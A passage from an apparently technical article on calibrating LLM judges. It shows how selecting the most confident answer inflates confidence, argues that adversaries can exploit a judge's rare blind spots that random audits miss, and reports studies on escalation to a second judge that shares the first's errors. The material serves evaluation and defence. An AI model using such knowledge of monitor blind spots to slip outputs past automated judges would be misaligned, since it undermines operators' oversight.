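where σ is the standard deviation of the scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates.

Suppose a model produces ten answers with an average chance of 60% of being right. The true chances have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the model's stated confidence adds random error with the same standard deviation. Then h² is 0.5, σ is 14.1 points and κ is about 1.54. The most confident answer has an average stated confidence of about 82% but only a 71% chance of being right. Choosing it is still better than choosing at random, but its confidence is 11 points too high, even though the model had no overall bias before the selection.

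Recalibration can correct this if the operator checks a random sample of all the candidates, which would show that answers marked 82% are right about 71% of the time. Alternatively, the operator could check only the answers the system selects, since those are the ones people will use. However, better checking may not be enough. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) argues that choosing the best of several answers can worsen calibration even when the program that scores them makes no random errors.

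A random sample is the wrong test when someone is trying to mislead the system. Suppose a judge model has a blind spot that affects one in a thousand ordinary cases. A random sample of 540 cases would miss it 58% of the time, and even a sample that included it would make it look unimportant. But someone who knows about the blind spot can submit only cases that trigger it. The relevant cases are the ones an adversary would choose, so testers should search for errors the judge makes with high confidence.

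Li and colleagues measured part of this vulnerability using pairs of responses in which the presentation favoured the wrong one. JEV's verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong on 1.5% of easy pairs but 7.9% of these. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would have restored accuracy to that of GPT-6 Astra alone, but would have required escalating 76% of the pairs. An operator can use such a test to decide how much extra review the threat justifies.

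Escalation also protects less if the second judge makes the same mistakes as the first. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of JEV's most confident errors in grading against written criteria and had other language models judge the same cases. Those models gave the same wrong answer as JEV 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from their usual grading habits. The two studies used different tasks and judges, but the contrast suggests that a second model may help least where the first is confidently wrong. Operators should test both judges on the cases selected for escalation before relying on one to catch the other's errors.
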